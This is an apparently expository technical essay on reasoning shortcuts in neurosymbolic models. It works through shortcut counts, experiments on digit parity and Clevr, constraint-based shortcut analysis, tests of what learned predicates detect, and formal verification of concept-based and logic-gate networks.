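Bortolotti and colleagues count the joint shortcuts by taking all pairs of α and β that label the training data correctly and subtracting those with the intended semantics. The count covers only deterministic maps, in which the same true concepts always produce the same predicate values.

The shortcuts for exclusive or can be counted by hand. With two true-or-false predicates, there are 256 possible concept maps and 16 possible rule maps. Of the 4,096 pairs, 168 give the right label for all four combinations of predicate values. Only 8 of these have the intended semantics, because the predicates can be in either order and each can be negated or not. The other 160 are joint shortcuts. If the rule is fixed, 16 concept maps fit the labels, of which one is the intended map and 15 are reasoning shortcuts.

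A larger example is MNIST-SumParity, in which the network classifies the sum of two handwritten digits as odd or even. For digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 reasoning shortcuts when the rule is given and about 100,000 joint shortcuts when it is learned, but these figures fit the four digits from 0 to 3.

Suppose the same network reads both digits. With the given rule, the label stays right if the network preserves the parity of every digit (whether it is odd or even) or reverses the parity of every digit. In either case, each of the four digits has two possible readings, which gives 16 + 16 = 32 maps. The network can also use the first symbol for the second digit and vice versa, as Marconato and colleagues mention for addition. This doubles the number to 64, including the intended map. For the five digits from 0 to 4, the same method gives 359 reasoning shortcuts and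 about 116 million joint ones, which agrees with the more detailed counts in the paper by Bortolotti and colleagues.

The number of joint shortcuts is so large mainly because many of them differ only in ways that have no effect. The learned rule for four digits is a table with 16 entries, one for each pair of symbols. If the network uses one symbol for both even digits and another for both odd digits, only four entries are ever used. The other 12 can contain anything, so 4,096 versions of the table behave identically.

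Bortolotti and colleagues also give a count that treats such versions as the same. Calculated by hand, this count is 120 joint shortcuts for four digits, about twice the number when the rule is given. For eight digits, they estimate 4.2 million instead of 5 × 10²⁰. The number when the rule is given is about 260,000. Learning the rule makes the problem worse, but by much less than it appears when such versions are counted separately.

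The count also depends on which concepts people regard as the true ones. For example, a network that merges all the even digits has the wrong predicates if they are meant to identify individual digits, but the right one if it is meant to identify odd numbers.

### When labels are enough

The paper's main theorem is that, under three assumptions, every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended semantics if the task has no deterministic joint shortcuts. This includes models that assign probabilities to concepts instead of definite values.

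The first, invertibility, is that the picture determines the true concepts. This fails if, for example, a bird's crown is hidden. The second is that two pictures with the same true concepts always have the same label.

The third, extremality, concerns the model. Suppose one combination of concepts makes the label "odd" certain and another makes "even" certain. If the network splits its probability between the two combinations, the label must become less certain. Systems based on probabilistic logic satisfy this, because an equal split gives each label a probability of 0.5. The network then can't divide its probability between two meanings without losing accuracy.

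A linear layer followed by a softmax may not satisfy this assumption. When Bortolotti and colleagues checked one trained layer, the assumption held for 95% of pairs, and the largest violation in the rest was about 0.001. They didn't examine a neural DNF model, which uses truth values rather than probabilities over concepts. The assumption may not hold in such a model because of leakage, in which an intermediate value carries extra information.

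Adding two digits meets the condition. If the network used one symbol for both 3 and 5, it couldn't tell 3 + 3 from 5 + 5, although the labels are 6 and 10. The same argument applies to any two digits, so each needs its own symbol, though any symbol can stand for any digit. If the label were instead the parity of the sum, replacing a 3 with a 5 would never change it, so the network could use one symbol for both.

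### What the networks learned

To test this, Bortolotti and colleagues had to compare the learned predicates, which have no names, with true concepts. They measured how strongly each predicate correlated with each labelled concept on test pictures, then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation.

Suppose predicate 1 has a correlation of 0.9 with shape and 0.8 with colour, and predicate 2 has 0.8 with shape and 0.1 with colour. Taking the highest correlation first would match predicate 1 with shape and leave predicate 2 with colour, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead matches predicate 1 with colour and predicate 2 with shape, for a total of 1.6.

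Matching by correlation recovers the right names if the model has the intended semantics. Otherwise it still returns a matching, even if every correlation is close to zero. In the exclusive-or example, with all four combinations equally common, `c1` has zero correlation with both `g1` and `g2`.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested Deep Symbolic Learning, which is closely related to pix2rule. It picks the most probable symbol for each image and looks up the combination of symbols in a truth table, which it learns together with the image network. The table is therefore a readable rule. They also tested a version with probabilistic logic, and an ensemble in which several image networks share one learned rule. DeepProbLog received the true rule and had to learn only the digits. The concept bottleneck had no concept labels, and the self-explaining network weighted its concepts differently for each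 image.

The table gives F1 scores for the labels, the matched predicates and the learned rule. Bortolotti and colleagues scored a rule by feeding it the true digits, translated into the network's symbols.

| Model | Addition: labels / predicates / rule | Parity: labels / predicates / rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rule given) | 0.98 / 0.99 / – | 0.99 / 0.43 / – |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.09 / 0.54 |
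| Self-explaining network | 0.97 / 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.49 / 0.53 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.07 / 0.52 |
| The same, probabilistic | 0.91 / 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.99 / 0.07 / 0.50 |
| Ensemble | 0.76 / 0.87 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.30 / 0.36 |

On addition, Deep Symbolic Learning learned to recognise and add digits without seeing labels for individual digits. On parity, it was almost as accurate, but its predicate score fell from 0.98 to 0.07.

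The score of 0.07 is what one would expect if the network had learned only "odd" and "even". The matching would pair the "even" symbol with one of the five even digits, say 4. Every 4 would then be labeled correctly, but only a fifth of the images labeled 4 would be 4s, so the F1 for 4 would be 0.33. One odd digit would also score 0.33 and the other eight digits would score 0, so the average would be 0.07.

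Measurements of concept collapse also support this reading. Bortolotti and colleagues define this as one minus the share of possible concept values that the network uses. Both versions of Deep Symbolic Learning score 0.80, which is what a network would score if it used two symbols for ten digits. Their predicates are therefore probably quite easy to name, though not as digits.

The rule scores for parity are also less worrying than they look. If the network uses only two of ten symbols, training affects only four of the 100 entries in its table. The other 96 should score at roughly chance, even though the table is right wherever the network uses it.

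The addition task also shows that a count of zero doesn't guarantee success in practice. The concept bottleneck in the table had a small entropy-based term added to its loss to help it fit the data. Without this term, it labelled sums just as well, but its predicate score dropped from 0.99 to 0.74 and its rule score from 1.00 to 0.37. Its label loss was also higher, at 0.26 instead of 0.11, so it hadn't reached the perfect fit that the theorem requires.

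Bortolotti and colleagues also used Clevr, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. Their scenes had two to four objects and fell into three classes defined by rules. One class requires a large cube and a large cylinder. Every model they tested had a label score of 0.99, but the predicate scores were between 0.19 and 0.25, and the learned rules scored 0.01. The rules that define the classes mention only two of the eight colours, blue and yellow, so a network can predict the labels without distinguishing the other six, such as red and green, from one another.

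The results on real driving scenes are weaker evidence because neither model was very accurate, so ordinary errors could explain much of the low predicate scores. A concept bottleneck scored 0.62 on the labels and 0.43 on the predicates, while DeepProbLog scored 0.69 and 0.44.

### The same digits in a new order

A network that has learned parity instead of digits still labels every pair of digits correctly. The harm becomes visible when the training data also leave out some combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck on pairs in which both digits were even, both were odd, or only the first was odd, then tested it on pairs in which only the second was odd.

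A network can fit the training pairs with a rule that is simpler than the true one:

```
sum_is_odd :- first_odd, not second_odd.
```

This rule is wrong for every pair in the new order. The table shows the label scores with and without two kinds of help. Concept labels identify the digits in the pictures, and rule supervision gives symbolic digits and the right answers to the rule layer.

| Concept labels | Rule supervision | Training order | New order |
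|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| none | full | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| full | none | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| full | full | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.01 is far worse than guessing, so the network had learned a rule that gives the wrong answer in the new case.

Concept labels alone weren't enough because the training pictures contain no evidence about the new order. The network can recognise a 4 and a 7 but has no basis for classifying 4 + 7 as odd unless it has learned something general about addition. Rule supervision can supply this information without pictures.

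More surprisingly, rule supervision alone had no effect on the labels. If the rule had been right for every pair of symbols, and the network had always chosen one definite symbol per image, it would also have been right on pairs in the new order. Such a network could fit the training pairs only by preserving every parity or reversing every parity, and either way the sum keeps its parity. So at least one of those two conditions must have failed. The rule itself scored only 0.56 on the training combinations, compared with 0.55 without supervision, which suggests that supervision hardly changed it.

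Even with both kinds of help, the rule scored only 0.69 on combinations in the new order, with a standard deviation of 0.27 over five runs. The rule wasn't reliably the intended one, even though the labels were right.

### What one can decide before training

When people supply the rules, they can look for possible shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the task as a constraint problem. Each of the network's outputs must be assigned one concept, and the rules and labels restrict which assignments are possible. If only the intended assignment satisfies all the restrictions, there is no shortcut.

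In Takemura and colleagues' first example, four outputs *n*₀ to *n*₃ should stand for the digits 0 to 3. The only restrictions are that *n*₀ and *n*₃ add up to 3 and that *n*₁ and *n*₂ add up to 3. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both, including one that swaps the meanings of *n*₁ and *n*₂. Fixing *n*₁ as 1 leaves two assignments, not the four they report, because *n*₂ must then be 2, and *n*₀ and *n*₃ must be 0 and 3 in either order.

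Takemura and colleagues prove that ruling out swaps between two concepts is necessary but not sufficient to fix what the concepts mean, because three or more concepts can rotate. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. The assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all work, but swapping two values in any of them breaks a restriction.

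An answer set solver can search for alternatives to the intended assignment, and this method has been proven to find one whenever one exists. If it finds any, a second algorithm adds restrictions until only the intended assignment remains. The search can take very long on large problems, since deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Confirming that a given assignment is a shortcut is easy, but ruling out every alternative may require checking an enormous number of them.

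The analysis also shows how many concept labels one would need. In favourable cases, each label rules out a large share of the remaining assignments, so the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of assignments. In the example with eight assignments, two labels are enough. Once we know that *n*₀ is 0, *n*₃ must be 3, and a label for *n*₁ determines the rest.

Takemura and colleagues concentrate on one-to-one assignments, but the networks in the parity experiments merged digits. Another of their examples shows why merging matters. It uses the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The intended assignment is the only one-to-one assignment that satisfies all four. But a network could also satisfy them by reading every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3, since the last two sums would become 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. The solver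 can also search for assignments that merge digits, and a designer who wants to rule out shortcuts would have to include them in the search.

The method applies only when the rules are explicit. Pix2rule has no explicit list of rules before training, so nobody could have used the method to predict that relation 6 would be unreadable.

### How far better tasks help

Exclusive or and parity may be unusually uninformative tasks. A realistic system might have more detailed labels, several tasks or a separate description of each object, each of which removes many shortcuts, but different ones. The exclusive or again allows an exact count. The last column of the table counts solutions in which each predicate matches one true concept, up to order and negation.

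| What the designer adds | Solutions that fit | With the right predicates and rule |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 168 | 8 |
| the true rule | 16 | 4 |
| a second task whose label is `g1` | 24 | 8 |
| reconstruction of the picture | 24 | 8 |
| concept labels for `g1` only | 4 | 2 |
| a separate network for each condition | 4 | 4 |
| concept labels for both | 1 | 1 |

A second task prevents merging here, because its label and the original label together distinguish all four combinations. Requiring the predicates to contain enough information to reconstruct the image also prevents merging. But neither prevents scrambling, so 16 of the 24 remaining solutions are joint shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues prove more generally that, even with enough extra tasks and every combination in the data, the labels guarantee only that different combinations of concepts get different combinations of predicate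 values.

When only one concept is labelled, the rule in two of the four remaining solutions doesn't use `c1`. In those two, `c1` correctly means `g1`, but `c2` is the XOR or its negation. A person who checked the labelled predicate would find it perfect and could easily conclude that the model was sound.

Processing the conditions separately removes every shortcut in this example, because a network that sees only one condition can't compute an exclusive or. But separate processing can't prevent merging within a single object. Bortolotti and colleagues processed the digits and Clevr objects separately in all their experiments, and the networks still merged the even digits.

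In theory, separate processing and reconstruction together should be enough for digits. If different digits must have different symbols, and each symbol depends on only one digit, the network can only rename the digits. In the experiments on a concept bottleneck, however, reconstruction didn't improve the predicates or the rule. One possible reason is that the part of the network that reconstructed the images also received extra numbers meant for handwriting style. If those numbers also recorded which digit it was, the network could reconstruct a 4 without a predicate for 4. The reconstruction error also had a weight of only 0.01 in the loss for parity.

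Two other remedies aim to spread the pictures over more symbols. Entropy maximisation rewards a network for using all its symbols equally often. Contrastive learning trains it to give similar outputs for altered versions of one picture and different outputs for different pictures. Contrastive learning reduced collapse, but neither method improved the predicate or rule scores, even when Bortolotti and colleagues combined both with reconstruction. A network can use all ten symbols and still assign 4s to any of five "even" symbols, depending on the handwriting. Supervising the rule didn't help either, as expected, because the task has shortcuts even when the rule is given.

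Only concept labels improved every measure. Marconato and colleagues say that finding effective remedies without a large annotation cost is still an open problem.

Goyal and colleagues prove that a type of concept bottleneck can recover the intended concepts from labels if training favours sparse solutions. But Bortolotti and colleagues, who cite this result, suspect that a sparsity penalty would have made their own driving model merge more concepts. The penalty's effect may therefore depend on how well the task meets the conditions of the proof.

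Separate processing is also harder to achieve when the predicates are relations. A network can describe each object separately, but a predicate such as `same_shape(X,Y)` needs the descriptions of both objects. The predicate can therefore combine shape and colour into a single test for a full match, as `c1` combines `g1` and `g2`, unless predicting the labels requires distinguishing a shape match from a colour match, as in PrediNet's task with four labels.

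## How can one test what a predicate detects?

Suppose a network learns a relation from pictures in which two objects either match in both colour and shape or differ in both. The relation is true of nearly all the matching pairs and almost none of the others. It might compare colours, compare shapes, require both to match, or accept a match in either. (This example and its numbers are illustrative.)

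Looking at pairs for which the relation is true, as Cingillioglu and Russo did with relation 6, wouldn't settle the question, because nearly all of those pairs would match in both respects. Examples can suggest a name for a predicate, but several names often fit the same examples.

Comparing the relation with labels wouldn't help either if the test pictures were like the training pictures. Suppose the relation is true of 98% of the matching pairs and 3% of the others, and both kinds are equally common. It would then agree with each of the labels "same colour" and "same shape" 97.5% of the time.

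### Pairs that match in only one respect

Testing new combinations of the two properties can help distinguish between the names. The table shows how often the relation is true for each combination, and how often it would be expected to be true if each name were exactly right.

| Pair matches in | Relation is true | Same colour | Same shape | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour and shape | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
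| colour only | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| shape only | 0.06 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only "same colour" fits the relation. If all four combinations are equally common, the relation agrees with "same colour" 96% of the time and with "same shape" 51.5% of the time, which is about chance.

A match in shape still raises the rate by 0.03. With 100 pairs per combination, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, but with 1,000 it would probably mean shape has a small effect. The relation might also compare brightness, if every colour in the pictures has its own brightness. Ruling that out would take pairs with different colours and equal brightness.

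Bortolotti and colleagues also used new combinations when they tested a network on odd and even digits in a new order, and the wrong labels revealed the problem. But labels can stay correct in every combination even when a predicate is wrong. In the driving example of Marconato and colleagues, the labels are correct for every combination of pedestrians and red lights, so a tester would find the error only by checking the value of `red_light` in a picture with a pedestrian and no red light.

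Such a check can also become outdated if the model is trained further. Marconato and colleagues give the hypothetical example of then training the same model on stop signs. Since the car has to stop for these too, `red_light` could start responding to them.

### How many pictures are enough?

If a predicate is wrong for 1% of pictures, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 300 independent pictures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A test of 300 pictures without a mistake therefore rules out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the limit *p* after *n* pictures without a mistake is the solution of

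(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly 3/*n*. For five pictures, the number per predicate in the robot experiments by Ye and colleagues, the exact limit is 45%.

The test pictures have to be independent, so thirty edited versions of each of ten photographs don't count as 300 pictures. They also have to be a random sample of the pictures the result is meant to cover, so a perfect score on 300 pictures of pentominoes doesn't put a limit on the error rate for striped squares.

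Rare combinations need their own samples. If only 1% of pictures contain a pair that matches in colour alone, a random sample of 300 contains about three of them. Even if the predicate is right on all three, its error rate on such pairs could be as high as 63%. Errors also add up within a rule. If each of the eight atoms in the extracted rule for "between" were wrong 1% of the time, at least one could be wrong in up to 8% of cases.

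### Changing one thing in a picture

A tester can edit one picture and see whether the predicate changes, instead of comparing different pairs. In a computer-generated picture, for example, the tester can repaint a red T green and leave every other pixel unchanged. If the predicate switches from true to false, the change in the T's colour must have caused it.

If an edit doesn't change the predicate's value, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose a relation is true when two objects match in either colour or shape. If the objects start out identical, repainting one leaves the relation true because the shapes still match, and changing only one object's shape leaves it true because the colours still match. A tester who made only these two edits would conclude that neither property matters. Geng and colleagues could have the same problem when they hide one word of a tweet at a time, because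 a second word might be enough to keep the conjunction true.

Edits can also reveal whether a predicate depends on parts of the picture that should be irrelevant. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, assume that each concept has a region of the picture that is enough to determine it. For "has apple", this is the area that contains the apple. They propose three measures, each averaged over the concepts:

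| Measure | What the tester does | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Locality leakage | changes the pixels outside the region in the most damaging way | the largest change in the predicted value |
| Locality intervention | swaps in another picture from the data with the same true value for the concept | the largest change in the predicted value |
| Locality masking | covers the region of an unrelated concept, such as a bowl | the average change, compared with the change from covering the apple |

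Raman and colleagues note that locality leakage can involve pictures that would never occur in practice. Swapping in a real picture avoids this, but the two pictures may also differ inside the region, for example if one apple is red and the other green. Someone has to mark the regions for masking, but it comes closest to changing one thing at a time.

Raman and colleagues found that many concept-based models fail these tests, sometimes even when the data contain no misleading correlations. If the value of "has apple" changes when someone covers the bowl, an explanation that mentions the apple is at best incomplete.

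Showing that edits outside a predicate's two regions don't affect it isn't enough to establish what it means. Relation 6 in pix2rule receives only the numbers for two patches, so nothing elsewhere in the picture can affect it once the system has selected its objects, but its meaning is still unknown. "Same colour" and "same shape" both depend on the same two regions, so only edits inside those regions can distinguish them.

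Photographs are harder to edit cleanly. Turning a face from "not smiling" to "smiling" may also change its hair colour, according to *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), and that paper's measure of success wouldn't register the extra change. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes an editing method that changed hair colour, gender and make-up at once, because the classifier relied on a cue correlated with all three. The paper's own method avoids this by moving along one learned direction at a time.

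An automatic check can catch some bad edits. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), which tests vision-language models, a detector and a segmentation model outline the object that the edit should change. The edit passes only if the picture changes enough inside the outline and very little outside it. In one example, the editor replaced seagulls with pigeons. The check can confirm that the background barely changed, but the birds' colour, size and shape may all have changed. If a predicate responded to this edit, a tester still wouldn't know which of these properties it detects.

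### Setting a predicate's value by hand

A tester can also set the predicate's value by hand, without changing the image, and see whether the label changes. *Concept-SAE* (2025) describes this experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. Men whom the classifier mistook for women often had low scores for "beard", "moustache" and "Adam's apple". Setting the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1 for men and 0 for women could correct the classifier's mistakes. This worked better in the deeper layers of a vision transformer, while in a convolutional network it worked well in both shallow and deep layers.

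The experiment shows that the classifier uses the "beard" score, but not that the score responds to beards. If the score tracked short hair, raising it could also push the prediction towards "male". The same limit applies to deleting atoms from a rule, which is how Cingillioglu and Russo found that relation 6 mattered most.

Replacing a predicted value with the true one is more informative, because it tests whether the rules use the predicate to mean what its name says. In the earlier example of leakage, correcting the value of `white_crown` turned a right answer into a wrong one. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) reports that such corrections consistently improved its model's accuracy, which suggests that the model's rules use the concepts as intended. Because the true values come from people, this result gives no evidence about how reliably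 the model detects the concepts in pictures.

### Training the network again

Training the same network from several random starts can show whether the data determine what a predicate means. In the example with two objects, one run might learn to compare colours and another to compare shapes. Both would give the right labels on pictures like the training pictures, but they would disagree about pairs that match in colour only. One can find such disagreements without labelling any pictures. Predicates are numbered arbitrarily, so one first has to pair them across runs, for example with the Hungarian algorithm.

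If the runs agree, the evidence is weaker, because every run may learn the same wrong property. For example, if colour is easier to compute than shape, they may all learn colour even when the designer wanted shape.

Debot and colleagues trained their model three times on each task. On two tasks with known rules, adding digits and classifying coloured digits as odd or even, every run recovered all the correct rules. On the coloured digits, the rules also marked colour as irrelevant. But every run used labels for all the concepts, so these results mainly show that the rules were stable.

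### Proving what a rule can't do

All the tests so far use samples. When a model's rules are explicit, one can also prove that a statement about them holds for every possible combination of predicate values.

Debot and colleagues designed their model, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), with such proofs in mind. For each class it learns a fixed list of rules, in which every concept is required, negated or irrelevant. When a picture comes in, one neural network predicts the concepts and another, the selector, chooses a rule from the list. The model then applies this rule to the concept values. A list for "apple" might look like this:

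```
apple :- red, round, not blue.
apple :- green, round, not blue.
```

To prove that the model never predicts "apple" when `blue` is true, a checker can go through all 16 combinations of the four concepts and, for each one, both choices the selector could make. Both rules are false whenever `blue` is true, so the property holds. The proof doesn't depend on how the selector works.

Adding the rule `apple :- round, on_table` would make the proof fail, because a round blue object on a table satisfies the rule. This would happen even if the selector never chose the rule for a blue object, since the checker has to cover every possible choice.

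Debot and colleagues checked two properties in this way. In a model of CelebA faces with 12 concepts, they verified that `bald` excludes the label "wavy hair". The concepts have 4,096 combinations of values, but reading the rules also shows the result, because every rule that can hold contains `not bald`. For the task of adding two digits, they verified that no rule requires one image to show two different digits. They suggest using established verification tools where a simple search would take too long.

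The proofs hold for any selector, but the selector makes the rules less informative as explanations. Debot and colleagues prove that CMR can compute any yes-or-no label with just three rules, without using the concepts in a meaningful way. One rule has no conditions, one requires every concept to be true, and one requires every concept to be false. The selector chooses the rule with no conditions to answer "yes", and one of the other two that is false for the current concept values to answer "no". To discourage this, they added a term to the training objective that favours rules resembling the concept values of the positive examples the rules apply to.

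A verified property limits the selector's influence on the label but doesn't eliminate it. A rule with no conditions would allow "apple" for a blue object, so the proof about `blue` would fail. But for a red, round object that isn't blue or green, the selector can still produce "yes" by choosing the first apple rule and "no" by choosing the second.

An experiment by Debot and colleagues shows that the selector supplies information. They removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1, so that the remaining concepts couldn't tell these two apart. If all digits are equally common, a model given only the remaining concepts can get at most 82% of the sums right. A decision tree using them scored 77.6%, but CMR scored 95.5%. The selector receives the image, so it must have provided some of the missing information, which a person who read only the rules wouldn't find.

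### What the proof leaves out

Like the earlier constraint about `pedestrian`, the proof about apples covers only the step from concept values to the label. If `blue` is false for a dark blue ball and `red` is true, the model can call the ball an apple, and the proof is still valid. If `blue` responded to yellow objects instead, the proof would guarantee that the model never calls a yellow object an apple, but it would guarantee nothing about blue objects.

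A proof of this kind can also be worthless. If `blue` is never true of any picture, then it is trivially true that the model never predicts "apple" when `blue` is true.

Testing the predicate can fill the gap. Suppose `blue` is true for all of 300 randomly chosen blue objects. Then, with 95% confidence, it misses at most about 1% of such objects. The proof rules out "apple" whenever `blue` is true, so the model can call at most about 1% of these objects apples. Checking the model's labels for the 300 objects directly would give the same limit, but testing the predicate also covers every other verified property that starts from `blue`, and the test remains valid if someone edits the rules and repeats the proof.

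Takemura and colleagues' solver search can show that only the intended concepts fit the rules and labels, but one has to test a network on new pictures to find out whether it still recognises those concepts.

### Proofs about logic gates

Networks made only of logic gates also suit formal proofs, because the whole trained network is already a logical formula. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, used a SAT solver, which either finds true-or-false values that satisfy a formula or proves that none exist.

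One property they checked is fairness. Their formula contains two copies of the network, with inputs that describe two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity. It requires that the copies give different labels and that the network's confidence in one of those labels is above a threshold. Confidence is the winning class's share of the output gates that are true, so if 40 are true for that class and 10 for the others, it is 0.8. Any solution the solver finds is a pair of people whom the network treats differently. If there is no solution, the network is fair in this sense for every input on which its confidence is above the threshold.

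Kresse and colleagues looked for the lowest threshold that gives this guarantee, using five data sets on topics such as credit and income. Their networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates. The fairness search finished within the eight-hour limit for nearly all of them, the exceptions being most of the German credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer.

They also checked whether any input reached the thresholds they found. For a related property, that small changes to the numerical inputs don't change the label, in some cases no input reached them, so the solver's result was correct but applied to none of the inputs.

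These networks have at most 900 gates, compared with 61 million in the largest of Petersen and colleagues' image networks. They also take their inputs from tables, so a guarantee about ethnicity refers to a column that people filled in. Kresse and colleagues leave complex image tasks to future work.

### Proofs that start from the pixels

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) includes the image networks in the proof, though people supply the rules. In its driving system, two networks receive the same dashcam image. One estimates the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front, and the other estimates the probabilities that the vehicle should brake and that it should accelerate. The rules require the vehicle to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and always to either brake or accelerate, but not both.

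The probability that the rules hold is

P(brake) + P(accelerate) × P(no red light) × P(no car in front)

If the networks give 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car, this is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724.

The method covers every picture whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most ε. It calculates lower and upper limits for each value the networks compute, layer by layer, and then for the probability that the rules hold. If the lower limit of this probability is above 0.5, the method certifies that no such change to the picture can make the system break the rules.

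The limits are safe but can be too pessimistic. Suppose the probability of braking is between 0.6 and 0.8, accelerating between 0.2 and 0.4, a red light between 0.5 and 0.7, and a car between 0.7 and 0.9. Using the worst value for each gives 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.606. But the probabilities of braking and accelerating must sum to 1, so when braking is 0.6, accelerating is 0.4, and the true minimum is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.612. The difference is tiny here, but such gaps can grow over many layers.

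| Largest change per pixel value (ε) | Test pictures with a certificate |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.00% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph. The method therefore couldn't certify any picture against a change that a camera would record. The system may still follow the rules under such changes, because the limits may be too loose to show that it does. Manginas and colleagues suggest training the networks to be easier to verify.

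The certificate shows only that the system stays consistent with its rules near a particular picture. Even if it covered large changes to the picture, it wouldn't show that the predicate for a red light detects red lights. If the object network misses a red light and the driving network accelerates, the rules still hold because the two errors match.

The evidence about what the predicates mean comes from labels. The object network was 97.2% accurate on about 630 test frames from 22 dashcam videos. Manginas and colleagues split the data by frame, so test frames may come from the same drives as training frames. Accuracy could be lower on a new road, and the certificates don't cover new roads either.
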